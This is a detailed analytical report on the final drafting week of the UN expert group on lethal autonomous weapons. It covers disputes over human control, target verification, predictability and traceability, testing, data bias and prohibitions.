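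The wording on legal reviews, however, became stricter. In the December text, states "should" conduct these reviews in addition to their legal obligations. By the last week, "should" had become "must", and "must" was still there on Friday, although the United States had asked to delete it.

### "Must", "should" and "are encouraged to"

In a treaty, "shall" creates an obligation. The agreed text is not binding, so no verb in it can do that. Delegations still spent hours on verbs, which in den Bosch called "something of a headache" on Wednesday.

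In a text like this, "must" indicates that a duty already exists elsewhere in law, "should" recommends an action, and "are encouraged to" only invites it. If states write "should" where the law already requires something, a government can later cite the text as evidence that the duty is optional. Writing "must" where no duty exists lets others cite the text as evidence that one does. In den Bosch gave up on the manufacturing paragraph because he could find no verb that avoided both problems.

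Turkey took the second risk seriously in its reservations on Friday. Its delegate said the text used "must" in paragraphs 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42, among others. Turkey understood the word to reflect only the obligations each state already had. This reading greatly weakens "must" in the sentence on legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the treaty's parties to review new weapons, and in den Bosch had used its exact wording in August. Turkey is not a party, so on its own reading the sentence requires nothing new of it.

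The same list suggests that "must not", the wording Russia wanted, replaced "it is prohibited" in paragraphs 31 and 32. Both paragraphs still began with "it is prohibited" on Thursday, but by Friday evening both contained "must". The United States had also proposed "must not be used if they are" for paragraph 31, citing the group's reports of 2019 and 2023. "Must not" forbids the same conduct, but "it is prohibited" states a legal ban more openly and would need less rewriting in a treaty.

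The dispute over incidents was about the word "must". The December text required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating, reporting and acting on possible violations. Russia called this close to a dictate about domestic matters and wanted the whole paragraph deleted. Pakistan replied that customary law already includes a duty to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and that the word "internal" left each state free to choose its own procedure. If Pakistan is right about the law, "are encouraged to" would present an existing duty as optional. In den Bosch shortened the paragraph but kept "must" in Thursday's draft. By Friday's numbering it should have been paragraph 45, which is not among those Turkey listed. Delegations may have softened the verb by then, or Turkey may have left the paragraph off its list, which it described as incomplete.

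## Human control and the checking of AI-selected targets

The Washington Post reported that one provision cut on the last day would have required people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. The December text had no such clause. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement Bonnie Docherty delivered on 1 September, lists the July draft's measures on the human role and does not include a check on targets. After the adoption, Human Rights Watch published a list of what had been cut from the text, and Brazil, Cuba and Mexico gave their own lists to the committee preparing the Review Conference, according to the United Nations transcript. None of these mentions a check on targets either. The four are unlikely to have all overlooked such an important requirement, so the Post was probably paraphrasing a clause with different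 wording.

### Two clauses that come close

The likeliest candidates are two of the measures that were meant to put human control into practice.

In the December text of the GGE on LAWS, states were to operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command. This included ensuring "assessment of legal obligations by a human", in particular for the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. The same sentence contained the reference to ethical considerations. A commander could arguably satisfy the assessment clause by considering the law once, before launch, for a whole mission.

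The parameters clause governed changes to a weapon's instructions. In December it covered only "mission parameters", but by July it also covered targets. Docherty described it as an assurance that only a human could change the system's target and mission parameters. If a commander sent a munition to attack radars inside a ten-kilometre square, a person would have to approve before the software could add missile launchers to its target list or widen the square. The clause would not require anyone to look at the radars the software found inside the square.

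| | Assessment clause | Parameters clause |
|---|---|---|
| What a person had to do | Assess the legal obligations, with the targeting functions in view | Make or authorise any substantial change |
| When | No set moment | Whenever the parameters changed |
| Objections on 1 September | United States, Israel, China | United States, Israel, China |
| Evidence that it is gone | Ethics, from the same sentence, is gone | France and Norway named it as missing |
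| Fit with the Post's description | Fair, but no check of each target | Fair only if the weapon adds a new kind of target |

The United Nations transcript of Tuesday afternoon records the objections. The American delegate said the assessment was not legally required. He proposed replacing it with assessments of a weapon's anticipated effects, including expected civilian deaths and damage. Israel wanted to keep only the opening words about the chain of command. China wanted to delete everything after "in particular". In the December wording, that would have removed the references to both the targeting functions and ethics.

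The American delegate said his government had raised concerns about the parameters clause all summer and still found it problematic, both practically and legally. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate the law of armed conflict, since software can lawfully update itself within limits that people have fixed beforehand. China feared that the clause would require constant human control. Belgium thought the clause was too weak because, as drafted, it let any human approve a change, including someone working for the manufacturer. It asked for the words "a human operating the system".

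Turkey was still interpreting the clause on changes to mission parameters in the last public meeting on Friday, according to the United Nations transcript. The following week, France told the preparatory committee that the report lacked several elements, including limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters. Norway later also named a lost clause on human authorisation of changes to mission and target parameters. Unless Turkey was working from an outdated draft, delegations must have cut the clause in the closed session after Friday's meeting. The Post's sources say some of the changes were made in that session.

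The assessment clause may have been removed slightly earlier. The parameters clause was sub-paragraph (c) on Tuesday and (d) on Friday, so delegations had probably inserted something ahead of it. The American proposal to give assessments of anticipated effects their own sub-paragraph would explain the move. If delegations accepted it, a sentence about a human assessing the law became one about estimating harm, and the same edit may have removed the reference to ethics. The Post reported the loss of ethics and target review side by side, which would make sense if both were cut from the same sentence.

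The parameters clause is somewhat more likely to be the one the Post described, because governments have confirmed its removal. The Post's documents may also have contained a clause that delegations drafted and dropped in private. But neither of the two known clauses would have required a person to look at every target before a strike, so the press described a stricter requirement than any in the public record.

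### Four meanings of a human check

The phrase "human review" causes much of the confusion because it can describe quite different arrangements. The munition sent to attack radars can illustrate four of them.

An operator can approve each target. The munition finds a radar, transmits an image, and waits for permission to attack it.

A commander can instead approve a profile for a class of targets, such as all radars of a certain type. The munition then attacks any object that matches, and nobody sees the particular radar beforehand. If the munition attacks a civilian radar because it also fits the profile, the error is in the profile itself.

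A human supervisor can be given the power to stop the munition. The attack then needs no approval and goes ahead unless the supervisor intervenes, which is possible only while the communications link holds and there is time to react.

Finally, people can limit how long a munition operates, where it operates and how many strikes it makes, for instance two hours, one valley and three strikes. These limits contain the damage if the munition goes wrong, but they don't help determine whether a given target is lawful.

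The measures in the December text covered the last three in some form, but none of them required anyone to approve each target.

The limit on the number of engagements came closest to requiring a person to check targets. In den Bosch dropped it in his August suggestions, apparently because "scale of operation" already covered it. Denmark welcomed the deletion, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the limit restored. Norway's delegate said it would make a weapon stop until someone reauthorised it, which keeps the results close to what the commander intended. If the limit were one, a person would have to authorise every attack but would not necessarily see the target.

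### Why a check of each target fits the text badly

The rules do not cover an attack when people have determined the specific target. An operator who examines a particular radar and approves the strike has arguably determined the target. A duty to check every target would therefore require governments to use autonomous weapons only in ways the rules do not cover.

Singapore also raised the practical objection that when an air-defence system faces threats arriving within seconds, a person is unlikely to think fast enough to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which no person can abort the attack. It argued that an autonomous weapon may do better because its onboard software can still call off the strike after that point.

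Defenders of a check can answer that it restricts how a weapon is used. The characterisation depends on what a weapon can do, so a government can own a weapon able to choose its own targets and still have to keep a person in the loop when using it. This is coherent, but it amounts to a ban on using the weapon's autonomy against targets. Some governments would welcome such a ban. Sri Lanka argued on Tuesday that commanders need real-time control to deactivate a weapon in time and to keep responsibility clear.

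A more modest option is to do the review before launch. Someone would check the target profile, the intelligence behind it, the area, and what else there might match the profile. Such a review is compatible with an autonomous weapon and is roughly what the assessment clause could have meant.

A rule could also require a human decision at some steps and not others. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes two researchers at the British defence ministry's laboratory, Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, who call for systems that require human input "in specific steps of the targeting cycle". For example, a navy could let a ship's gun fire at incoming missiles on its own but require a person to confirm before it fired at a boat. Such a rule would need to specify which targets and settings require confirmation, and the draft had nothing that detailed.

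### The duty to verify targets

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and establishing which actual person or object the attack will hit.

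In an ordinary strike, people can do all of this beforehand. Under the NATO procedure Sari describes, staff check whether a proposed target is a lawful military objective before it goes on a list for attack. The crew must make a positive identification before firing, confirming by sight, electronic sensors or other means that the object in front of them is the one on the list.

When an attack with an autonomous weapon begins, the operator knows only the category of target. Lawyers disagree about when verification must be complete. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that the operator must complete it before launch. Sari argues that this is impossible because the duty to verify applies to the actual object, and so continues until the weapon has identified it.

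Suppose an operator releases a weapon against armoured vehicles at 9:00 and it selects one at 9:40. In the ICRC's view, the operator must already have good enough grounds at 9:00 to treat whatever the weapon will hit as military. That is realistic for a short mission against tanks where there are no civilians, but much less so for one against trucks near a town. This difference helps explain why the ICRC wanted to restrict the weapons to targets that are military by nature. In Sari's view, part of the verification must still happen at 9:40, when perhaps only the machine can do it. That leaves open which of the four parts people may hand over to the machine.

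The timing of verification also affects the proportionality assessment, because an attacker can weigh civilian harm against military advantage only after establishing that the target is military. If verification is incomplete at launch, so is that assessment. Norway made a related point on Tuesday. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians. This can mean reassessing an attack as circumstances change, so a judgment made before activation will not always be enough.

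Russia is a party to the treaty, so the duty binds it directly. Sari, citing the ICRC's study of customary law, treats the duty as customary. If it is, it also binds the United States and the other states outside the treaty. Turkey might dispute this, since it questions how much of the treaty has become customary law. Speaking on Tuesday about the law on attacks in general, the US delegate said that it always requires three measures: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm.

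Deleting a clause from a non-binding text does not change these duties. A Russian commander's duty to do everything feasible to verify a target was the same on 5 September as on 4 September. Panama said in the preparatory committee that nobody may interpret the elements in a way that conflicts with existing obligations.

Governments lost a chance to agree on how the duty to verify targets works when a machine picks them. Article 57 does not specify how long before an attack a commander may verify a target, or whether software may do part of the verification. Military lawyers could have cited an agreed clause on those questions. Without one, a government can adopt the reading that suits its weapons, and in later negotiations it can point out that the group considered such wording and left it out.

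### The argument over "control"

The text still requires "control and human judgment". Several delegations said on Tuesday that the July draft had "human judgment and control", and they treated the new order as a new suggestion by the chair. Israel supported the new order because the older phrase, read as a single concept, could suggest continuous human control over a weapon in operation. The United Kingdom argued that armed forces control weapons through technical and organisational measures as well as people, and that the judgment is what must remain human.

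Pakistan replied that humans carry out all of those measures as well. They set the area, the duration and the target profile. If the text attached "human" only to judgment, readers could conclude that a machine might control itself. Belgium said it had originally wanted "meaningful human control" and that "human judgment and control" was already a concession.

Thursday's draft dropped "human" in two places, including the measure on the chain of command. Washington may not have wanted the word removed there, since two days earlier the American delegate had proposed "a responsible chain of human command and control" for that measure. Another paragraph of the draft, on accountability, kept the full phrase, according to the United Nations transcript.

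These changes probably matter less than the campaigners feared. On Thursday, Stop Killer Robots itself acknowledged that the draft still recognised control as something humans exercise, and France described the adopted text the same way the following week. A lawyer would struggle to argue from that text that a weapon can provide its own control.

The more important dispute was whether a person must be able to act on a judgment after launch. Under the chair's wording, people could exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine" that the use would comply with the law. Pakistan objected that a commander could then meet the condition by concluding in good faith beforehand that the use would be lawful, regardless of whether he could restrain the weapon. Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation.

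Singapore and Finland read this as requiring someone to be able to intervene at any moment. Norway said it meant only that when the law calls for a judgment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that time. Israel objected that even the chair's wording could require a human determination for each use. It wanted the paragraph to deal with the lawful result without specifying the process.

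Pakistan described its difference with the United States as one between care and capacity. If a weapon cannot be recalled, even a careful commander cannot keep it from hitting a bus that pulls up beside the target. The United States did propose a separate measure for redirecting, suspending or cancelling an engagement, "to the extent feasible".

### "As feasible" and the optional menu

Much of the American drafting contained that qualification. The delegate pointed out that feasibility is a familiar idea in the law on precautions and in the convention's own protocols. He said states would still have to take the three measures he considered always necessary, but feasibility would affect how thoroughly people carried them out. An officer with ten minutes can assess less than one with a day. He thought other measures, such as deactivating a weapon or intervening during its operation, were sometimes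 impossible.

On Thursday, Sri Lanka and Stop Killer Robots opposed the words "as feasible" in the paragraph on the factors people should consider when exercising control and judgment. Sri Lanka's delegate argued that the words turned a legal duty into an operational preference, and that in intense fighting a government could defend an unmonitored attack by calling monitoring unfeasible.

Article 57 sets a demanding standard by requiring an attacker to do *everything* feasible. A commander told to consider the circumstances "as feasible" has more room to stop early. The objection cannot be to the word "feasible" alone, because Article 57 uses it too.

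When delegations reached the paragraphs on bias on Thursday, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Belgium objected that "as feasible" was weaker than the previous wording, "as far as possible". Norway pointed out that the paragraphs used "should", so they would not demand the impossible even without a qualifier. The American delegate, who joked that his team had been "a cheerleader for feasible", suggested deleting both qualifiers, and in den Bosch agreed.

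A similar disagreement concerned the whole list of measures. The ICRC insisted on Tuesday that all are necessary for any autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. It noted that the list set no maximum area or duration and that two measures required only that a user *can* do something. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "include inter alia" would turn safeguards into options.

Israel wanted the text to say that the measures "can include, where appropriate" the listed items. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, and Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. Both governments were otherwise ready to accept the chair's draft, so resistance extended well beyond the United States and Russia. Norway thought the chair's opening sentence was clever because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan was willing to accept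 that, as long as the list did not become a set of options to pick from.

The Americans asked for firmer language on one measure. The draft referred to ensuring that those responsible "can" limit a weapon's effects. The US delegate said this was not strong enough, because the law requires people to actually limit the effects where necessary. But the same proposal made the measure depend on what existing rules require, so it would add little to them.

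### How three governments read the result

The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains that the US government believes sufficient human judgment varies with the weapon, the mission and even the function within a weapon. The United States refused "human control" in March for that reason. In September its delegate praised the agreed paragraphs for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment" in upholding compliance with the law. The United States could accept the concept once the wording presented control as a way to comply with existing rules.

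Russia objects less to the term itself. It told the preparatory committee that human control is an important element in ensuring compliance, but that states should decide on its specific forms and methods. On that reading, one army could require an operator to approve each strike, another could consider it enough to set a boundary on a map, and both could claim to follow the text.

Turkey said on Friday that the references to control and judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Many supporters of a treaty would agree with the second point, and Norway, Pakistan and Ireland had all accepted wording to that effect. They differ from Turkey on whether the text should add anything to the law.

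### A thousand targets in a day

According to IANS, the Post had previously reported that the American military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war between the United States and Iran. That figure gives an idea of how many targets may need checking in practice.

One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty people working around the clock would have about 29 minutes per target. If each worked only an eight-hour shift, the time would fall to just under ten minutes, or less than five if two of them had to approve every target.

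These are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The figure does not account for how many people reviewed the targets or how many of the targets the military struck. Staff may also have prepared much of the material before the war. Half an hour may be enough to confirm that a site is still an air base, but finding out who is inside a house can take days.

The chatbot was a decision-support system, so the Geneva rules would not have applied to it, with or without the clause the Post described. They would have applied only if the military had passed the chatbot's output to a weapon that chose among the targets by itself. Article 57 applies to the people who decide on attacks, whatever software they use.

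The value of human review depends partly on what information the reviewer can see. Sari cites reports that Habsora, an Israeli system, checks whether a flagged phone is at a particular address before it generates an alert. A reviewer who sees only that match can confirm that the phone's location matches the address, but needs other information, and time to look for it, to find out who is carrying the phone or who else lives there.

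The effect of human review also depends on whether the reviewer checks each target. Suppose, for illustration, that software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who examines every one and catches four-fifths of the errors leaves 10 wrong targets on the list. If automation bias leads the same reviewer to examine only one proposal in ten and approve the rest unchecked, about 46 wrong targets remain. The records would look the same in both cases, because a person has approved every target that remains.

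Approval also determines whom a court or a commander can hold responsible. Sri Lanka and Panama gave this as a reason for insisting on human control. But an officer who had 86 seconds and a screen of matching data may have to answer for an error that nobody in that position could have found, while the people who set the pace and chose the software are harder to hold responsible.

The December text dealt with some of this outside the paragraphs on control. States were to take measures against automation bias, provide understandable interfaces, and train personnel in what the weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do. They did not have to give a reviewer a minimum amount of time or a source of information independent of the software.

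## Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons

People can judge beforehand whether an attack will be lawful only if they have some idea of what the weapon will do. Paragraph 39(c) of the draft dealt with this, as part of a list of steps by which states "should" make sure that people can understand an autonomous weapon and its effects. In the version that in den Bosch circulated in August, states were to ensure that a weapon identified, selected and engaged targets predictably and reliably, and that its functioning and effects were predictable, explainable and traceable. These words come from engineering more than from law. In den Bosch called them "the abilities", and delegations never agreed on what they meant.

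### Four different properties

On 3 September a delegate from the University of Nottingham defined each term, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. Reliability is the probability that a weapon functions correctly and has the effects people anticipate. Predictability means that people can reliably anticipate the weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. Traceability means recording and keeping its inputs, outputs and behaviour so that someone can reconstruct them. Explainability means that people understand its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions.

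A weapon can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose a drone searches for lorry-mounted rocket launchers and always mistakes one make of crane lorry for a launcher. Once testers have found the mistake, they can predict it, and a commander can keep the drone away from building sites. The drone is predictable, but it is not reliable where those cranes are common. A second drone is reliable because it is right 99 times in 100, but its errors are unpredictable because nobody can tell what causes them.

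A weapon can be traceable without being explainable, and vice versa. A drone may transmit every image it took and every score it calculated, which lets investigators establish that it rated a school bus as a 94% match for a launcher. If a neural network with millions of internal weights produced the score, they may still be unable to find out why. An old air-defence gun that fires at anything approaching above a set speed is easy to explain, but if it keeps no log, nobody can reconstruct what it detected on a particular night.

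### In and out of the draft

The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS did not include the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" or "explainable". It did require that the people responsible for a weapon's use be able to "adequately" anticipate and control its effects, which is much of what predictability means.

In Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the expert group on 4 March, Lauren Barnard argued that understanding a weapon's effects depends on its being predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. She asked the group to restore text on these properties in one of two parts of the draft, so some earlier version must have contained it. Ireland later confirmed that the text of 5 June included predictability, reliability and traceability.

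By 3 September, only "explainable" had been cut from the draft. The following week, according to the United Nations transcript, Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Cuba told the preparatory committee that the adopted text also lacked "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable".

Brazil's delegate went further and said that the references to reliability, predictability and traceability had been in "all the previous versions of the rolling text", but the December version shows that this is wrong. *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a list kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, includes full versions from November 2024 and May 2025, which Brazil may have had in mind. Ireland referred only to the June text, so its claim is safer to repeat.

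### The argument for the clause

Pakistan made the fullest case for the clause on Wednesday, when its number was 40(c). Its delegate called the four concepts "the load-bearing connection" between control over a weapon and accountability for its use, according to the United Nations transcript of that morning. The argument has three premises:

1. To attack lawfully, people must be able to anticipate the effects of the attack.
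2. They can do so only if the weapon behaves predictably and does so consistently.
3. Nobody can hold a person to account afterwards without tracing and explaining what the weapon did.

The need to anticipate a weapon's effects follows from the rule of proportionality. Switzerland asked on Thursday how anyone could assess collateral damage from a weapon whose effects they could not predict. Israel had already addressed this question when discussing the draft's separate prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects. Its delegate said the law requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected damage from the information reasonably available, and that the unexpected often happens in battle.

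This is a good argument against demanding certainty. But a reasonable estimate needs some evidence, and there is very little if nobody knows how the weapon behaves. The United States had itself named an assessment of anticipated effects among the measures the law always requires, and its complaint about the paragraph was narrower. The American delegate said that no rule obliges states to understand a weapon in the abstract, so the text had to connect that understanding to the rules on attacks.

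Turkey doubted that any weapon could be predictable enough. Its delegate said absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for learning systems. Read literally, the clause could require a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, including a human operator. Pakistan answered that it was not seeking absolute predictability and would consider any qualifier. Norway thought nobody reading the clause in good faith would think it required certainty.

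Armed forces already use weapons that are predictable only in this looser sense. Gunners cannot predict exactly where a single shell will land, but they know how widely shells scatter and can plan for it. Turkey's phrase "learning systems" also covers systems that keep learning during a mission as well as those that are trained beforehand and stay fixed in use. Testers can measure how a fixed system behaves, but a system that keeps learning can change after they test it.

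Pakistan said it did not see how states could ensure accountability without traceability, and In den Bosch agreed. Turkey had argued on Wednesday that the law on individual criminal responsibility was not fully settled for attacks in which a system picks the target. In den Bosch answered that this difficulty was "exactly why" the draft included terms such as traceability.

Pakistan's premise is probably too strong. Courts convicted commanders long before weapons kept logs, using evidence from orders, witnesses and wreckage. But an autonomous weapon has no crew to testify about what they saw, and a munition that explodes on its target destroys any record it has not already transmitted. Without that record, investigators may be unable to tell a reckless order from a malfunction.

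Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the four properties help people obey the law, not that the law already requires weapons to have them. Ireland and Switzerland considered that help reason enough to include the properties. Ireland pointed out that the convention's amended protocol on mines contains engineering parameters that general humanitarian law does not clearly prescribe. Switzerland noted that a clause with "should" can recommend measures beyond what the law requires.

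### Which words governments disputed

At least fourteen governments spoke in favour of the terms on Wednesday. The others disagreed about which words were the problem. The table shows their positions that day, before in den Bosch rewrote the clause.

| Government | Reliable | Predictable | Traceable | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | No objection | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| Russia | No objection by name | Define first | Define first | Define first |
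| India | Willing to work on it | Willing to work on it | Reservations | Reservations |
| Israel | Accept with "sufficiently" | Accept with "sufficiently", but not for effects | Delete | Delete |
| United States | Move to the testing clause | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |
| Turkey | Add "adequately" | Add "adequately" | No comment | No comment |
| United Kingdom | Keep | Add "sufficiently" | Replace with "explainable" | Keep |

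None of these governments asked to remove the idea of reliability from the text. Even the American proposal kept it, as something states should assess through testing. Yet Norway and Brazil said afterwards that the final report did not reflect the need for reliable weapons.

"Traceable" caused more confusion. Israel said it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to the law, and India did not know what it would require of weapon designers. The United Kingdom said engineers use the term for the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs, and that it is generally not about tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker, according to the United Nations transcript of Wednesday afternoon. India proposed "proper tracing and record keeping" to stop weapons from reaching terrorists. A reader could therefore take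 "traceable" to refer to the person who gave the order, the software's calculations, or the whereabouts of the weapon.

Russia said it was ready to work on definitions, either in the clause or separately, but could not accept the terms without them. The Nottingham delegate supplied definitions the next day, and no government took them up in the public meeting.

China's delegate wanted to delete three of the words out of respect for each country's jurisdiction and military circumstances, and to avoid interfering in domestic affairs. Definitions would not have resolved that objection, and China could find a clearer standard even less welcome than a vague one.

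### Why "adequately" did not save the clause

The July draft had "adequately" before "predictable and reliable". In den Bosch removed it in August because he considered it ambiguous. France, Turkey, Australia, Singapore and Japan then asked for the clause to include it or a similar word. France noted that the group's 2023 report had used such a qualifier, and that total explainability may not always be possible or necessary in weapons that use machine learning.

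On Thursday he restored "adequately", but only before "reliable", the word that had met the least resistance. He moved "predictable" to the second half of the sentence, beside "traceable", where it had no qualifier. Turkey welcomed the restored qualifier and asked for a second one.

On Wednesday Israel's delegate had offered to accept a clause about "sufficiently predictable and reliable" functioning if the second half of the sub-paragraph was deleted. On Thursday the second half still contained "traceable", and Israel supported the American request to delete the whole sub-paragraph. In den Bosch had dropped "explainable" and kept "traceable", the opposite of what the United Kingdom had suggested.

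Adding "adequately" could settle only disagreements about degree. It could reassure Turkey that perfection was not required, but it could not clarify for India what "traceable" meant or for the United States which legal rule the clause served. The Nottingham delegate complained that "adequately reliable" left the expected standard unclear because it did not specify what the reliability had to be adequate for.

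Pakistan, Ireland and Switzerland, which supported the clause, were all open to tying the paragraph more closely to compliance with humanitarian law, which was the American delegate's general request. A clause calling for weapons to be predictable and reliable enough for their users to follow the rules on attacks might have satisfied most delegates. The American delegate was open to reworking the clause but warned that this would take "quite a bit more work".

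There was little time to discuss sub-paragraph 39(c). Seven governments defended the concepts on Thursday afternoon and two wanted the sub-paragraph deleted. With six more speakers waiting, in den Bosch assumed that none of them had "a magic solution" and set it aside. There is no public record of what happened to it afterwards.

Deletion was probably the easiest option by Friday night, because it spared delegations from agreeing on any definitions. Supporters of the concepts could also regard the loss as temporary. Ireland had said the important thing was to have the concepts in the text so that "our successors can carry them forward". Future negotiators can still find them in the June draft, but can no longer present them as accepted by every government.

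### What tests can establish

Paragraph 39(a) of the draft also called for testing and evaluation. In den Bosch had gradually narrowed this language to simulations so that nobody could read it as permission to test weapons on a battlefield. Brazil shared that concern. But a simulation is useful only to the extent that it resembles the place where people will use the weapon, and delegations disagreed about how close the resemblance had to be.

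Ireland said purely virtual simulations would not be enough. Mexico wanted tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat. The ICRC suggested simulations that represent the expected operational environment "to the extent feasible", and several governments liked the idea. The United Kingdom wanted simulations only "when necessary", since other methods might establish a weapon's performance.

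A joint statement by Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security noted that the draft had also lost an earlier version's reference to "variable" environments. According to the statement, without that word a state could test a weapon in a limited range of conditions that did not match its actual use. For example, a weapon might pass every trial in a desert and then be used in a wet forest.

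Stop Killer Robots had gone further in March. It argued that simulations indicate only how simpler, deterministic systems (those that always respond to the same input in the same way) will behave, and that they cannot reliably test more complex ones. The campaign regards this as a reason not to use the more complex weapons, though Turkey and France would presumably see it as grounds for a modest standard.

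If a weapon completes 300 independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 100 uses. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Both conclusions hold only for conditions like those in the trials.

Even an accurate test result does not determine how a weapon will perform in the field. Suppose software that classifies vehicles as military or civilian correctly flags 95% of military vehicles in tests and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. The table shows what it would flag, on average, among 1,000 vehicles.

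| Situation | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flagged vehicles that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 military, 950 civilian | 47.5 | 19 | 71% |
| 10 military, 990 civilian | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 50 military, 950 civilian, with civilian errors doubled to 4% | 47.5 | 38 | 56% |

The software is identical in the first two situations and classifies about 98% of all vehicles correctly. But where military vehicles are rarer, about two-thirds of the vehicles it flags are civilian. A commander whose weapon attacked everything the software flagged would hit mostly civilian vehicles there, but mostly military ones in the other situation. The last row shows what could happen if dust, snow or unfamiliar vehicles made the software wrong about civilian vehicles twice as often.

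The mix can also change during an attack. Once a weapon has destroyed 40 of the 50 military vehicles in the first situation, the area looks much like the second, and most of what it flags next will be civilian.

With the same weapon and test report, a commander can foresee all this if they know roughly how many military vehicles are in the area, but not otherwise. Predictability therefore depends partly on intelligence about the area, which no manufacturer can build into the weapon. The United Arab Emirates made a related point when it asked for a clear link between testing and the conditions in which people will use the system.

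### Bias in the data

A single error rate can also hide large differences between types of vehicle. Suppose the 950 civilian vehicles in the example are 900 cars and 50 farm lorries. The classifier wrongly flags nine of the cars (1%) and ten of the lorries (20%). That is 19 vehicles in total, or 2%, the same rate as in the tests. The likely cause is training on thousands of pictures of cars and very few of farm lorries.

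In a farming district where all 950 civilian vehicles are such lorries, the software would flag 190 of them, and only 20% of all the vehicles it flagged would be military. The people most at risk would be those whose vehicles the developers had photographed least.

The December text recommended that states prevent and mitigate "unintended bias, including bias in data sets", as far as possible. By August the paragraph also mentioned AI models. The United States wanted to add "other technological components" and to limit the paragraph to bias that makes attacks on civilians or civilian objects more likely. Norway would accept civilians as an example but did not think protecting them was the only purpose. Bias can also cause a weapon to overlook one type of enemy tank, which is a military failure even if no civilian is hurt.

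Turkey accepted the wording but did not want it to discourage AI models that can withstand jamming. Stop Killer Robots argued that states can reduce bias but never eliminate it, and that weapons would reproduce racism, sexism and ableism with lethal results. It concluded that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

Italy's delegate said explainability, which in den Bosch removed from the text on Thursday, was necessary to mitigate bias, because people who understand how a system reaches a result can identify what is distorting it. In the farming example, test results broken down by type of vehicle would reveal the problem without any explanation, but testers would first have to think of separating out farm lorries. An explanation of individual errors could lead them to do so.

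The paragraphs on bias fared better than 39(c). Norway told the preparatory committee that the adopted report highlights the need to mitigate bias. Mexico wanted firmer provisions.

### What the rest of the text covers

The joint statement from Utrecht and the Asia Pacific institute anticipated that 39(c) might fail. It argued that covering the substance of the four concepts throughout the text was more useful than listing their names in one sub-paragraph, and that the text already did much of this.

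The statement relied mainly on the prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects for predictability. Brazil and the ICRC later said that prohibition was also missing from the final report. The requirement that people can understand a weapon and its effects remains. It also covers part of explainability, though a user can know what a weapon will do without knowing why.

The provisions on testing and bias also supported reliability, and both very probably survived the cuts. However, France told the preparatory committee that the report does not specify the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations, so a government can decide what counts as an adequate test.

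Traceability was the concept least represented in the rest of the draft. The joint statement proposed adding a sentence to the paragraph on incidents saying that states should keep records, such as operational logs, sufficient to review how a weapon had functioned. The United Kingdom noted that Thursday's draft instead removed the paragraph's words on investigation and reporting, and no longer specified the purpose of the internal mechanisms. Nothing in the public accounts of the adopted text suggests that states must, or even should, record what their weapons detected before firing.

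## Prohibition, ethics and the reach of existing law

The measures on testing and bias concern weapons that armed forces may lawfully use. Paragraphs 31 to 33 of the 3 September draft stated which autonomous weapons, and which uses of them, are unlawful.

Governments can prohibit all use of a weapon, as the convention's laser protocol does for lasers designed to blind people permanently. They can also prohibit only particular uses. Under the protocol on incendiary weapons, an air force may drop firebombs on an isolated army camp but not on a barracks in the middle of a town. And they can restate, for one kind of weapon, a prohibition that already covers all weapons. The incendiary protocol does this when it forbids attacks on civilians with incendiary weapons, because attacking civilians is unlawful with any weapon.

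Restating an existing rule makes it harder for a government to argue later that the rule does not apply to a new weapon, even though the restatement creates no new duty.

### What the three paragraphs prohibited

Paragraph 31 covered weapons that nobody can use lawfully, such as inherently indiscriminate ones. It adds nothing to the list of banned weapons, although it reads like a ban on weapons as such, because it identifies them only by their unlawfulness. The threshold is also high. The maker of a crude drone that dives at any warm, moving body could argue that it is not inherently indiscriminate, because an army could release it over a trench line with no civilians for miles around.

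Paragraph 32 of the December text of the GGE on LAWS barred states from using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. Using the same weapon could therefore be lawful in one place and prohibited in another.

Paragraph 33 prohibited making civilians or civilian objects the object of an attack, in wording very close to the incendiary protocol's. According to Wednesday afternoon's United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom backed an American redraft that moved the words "protected as such" because it better reflected the difference in how the law treats civilians and civilian objects. The difference is probably that a civilian who fights remains a civilian but loses protection from attack while taking part, whereas a house that soldiers use as a firing position stops being a civilian object.

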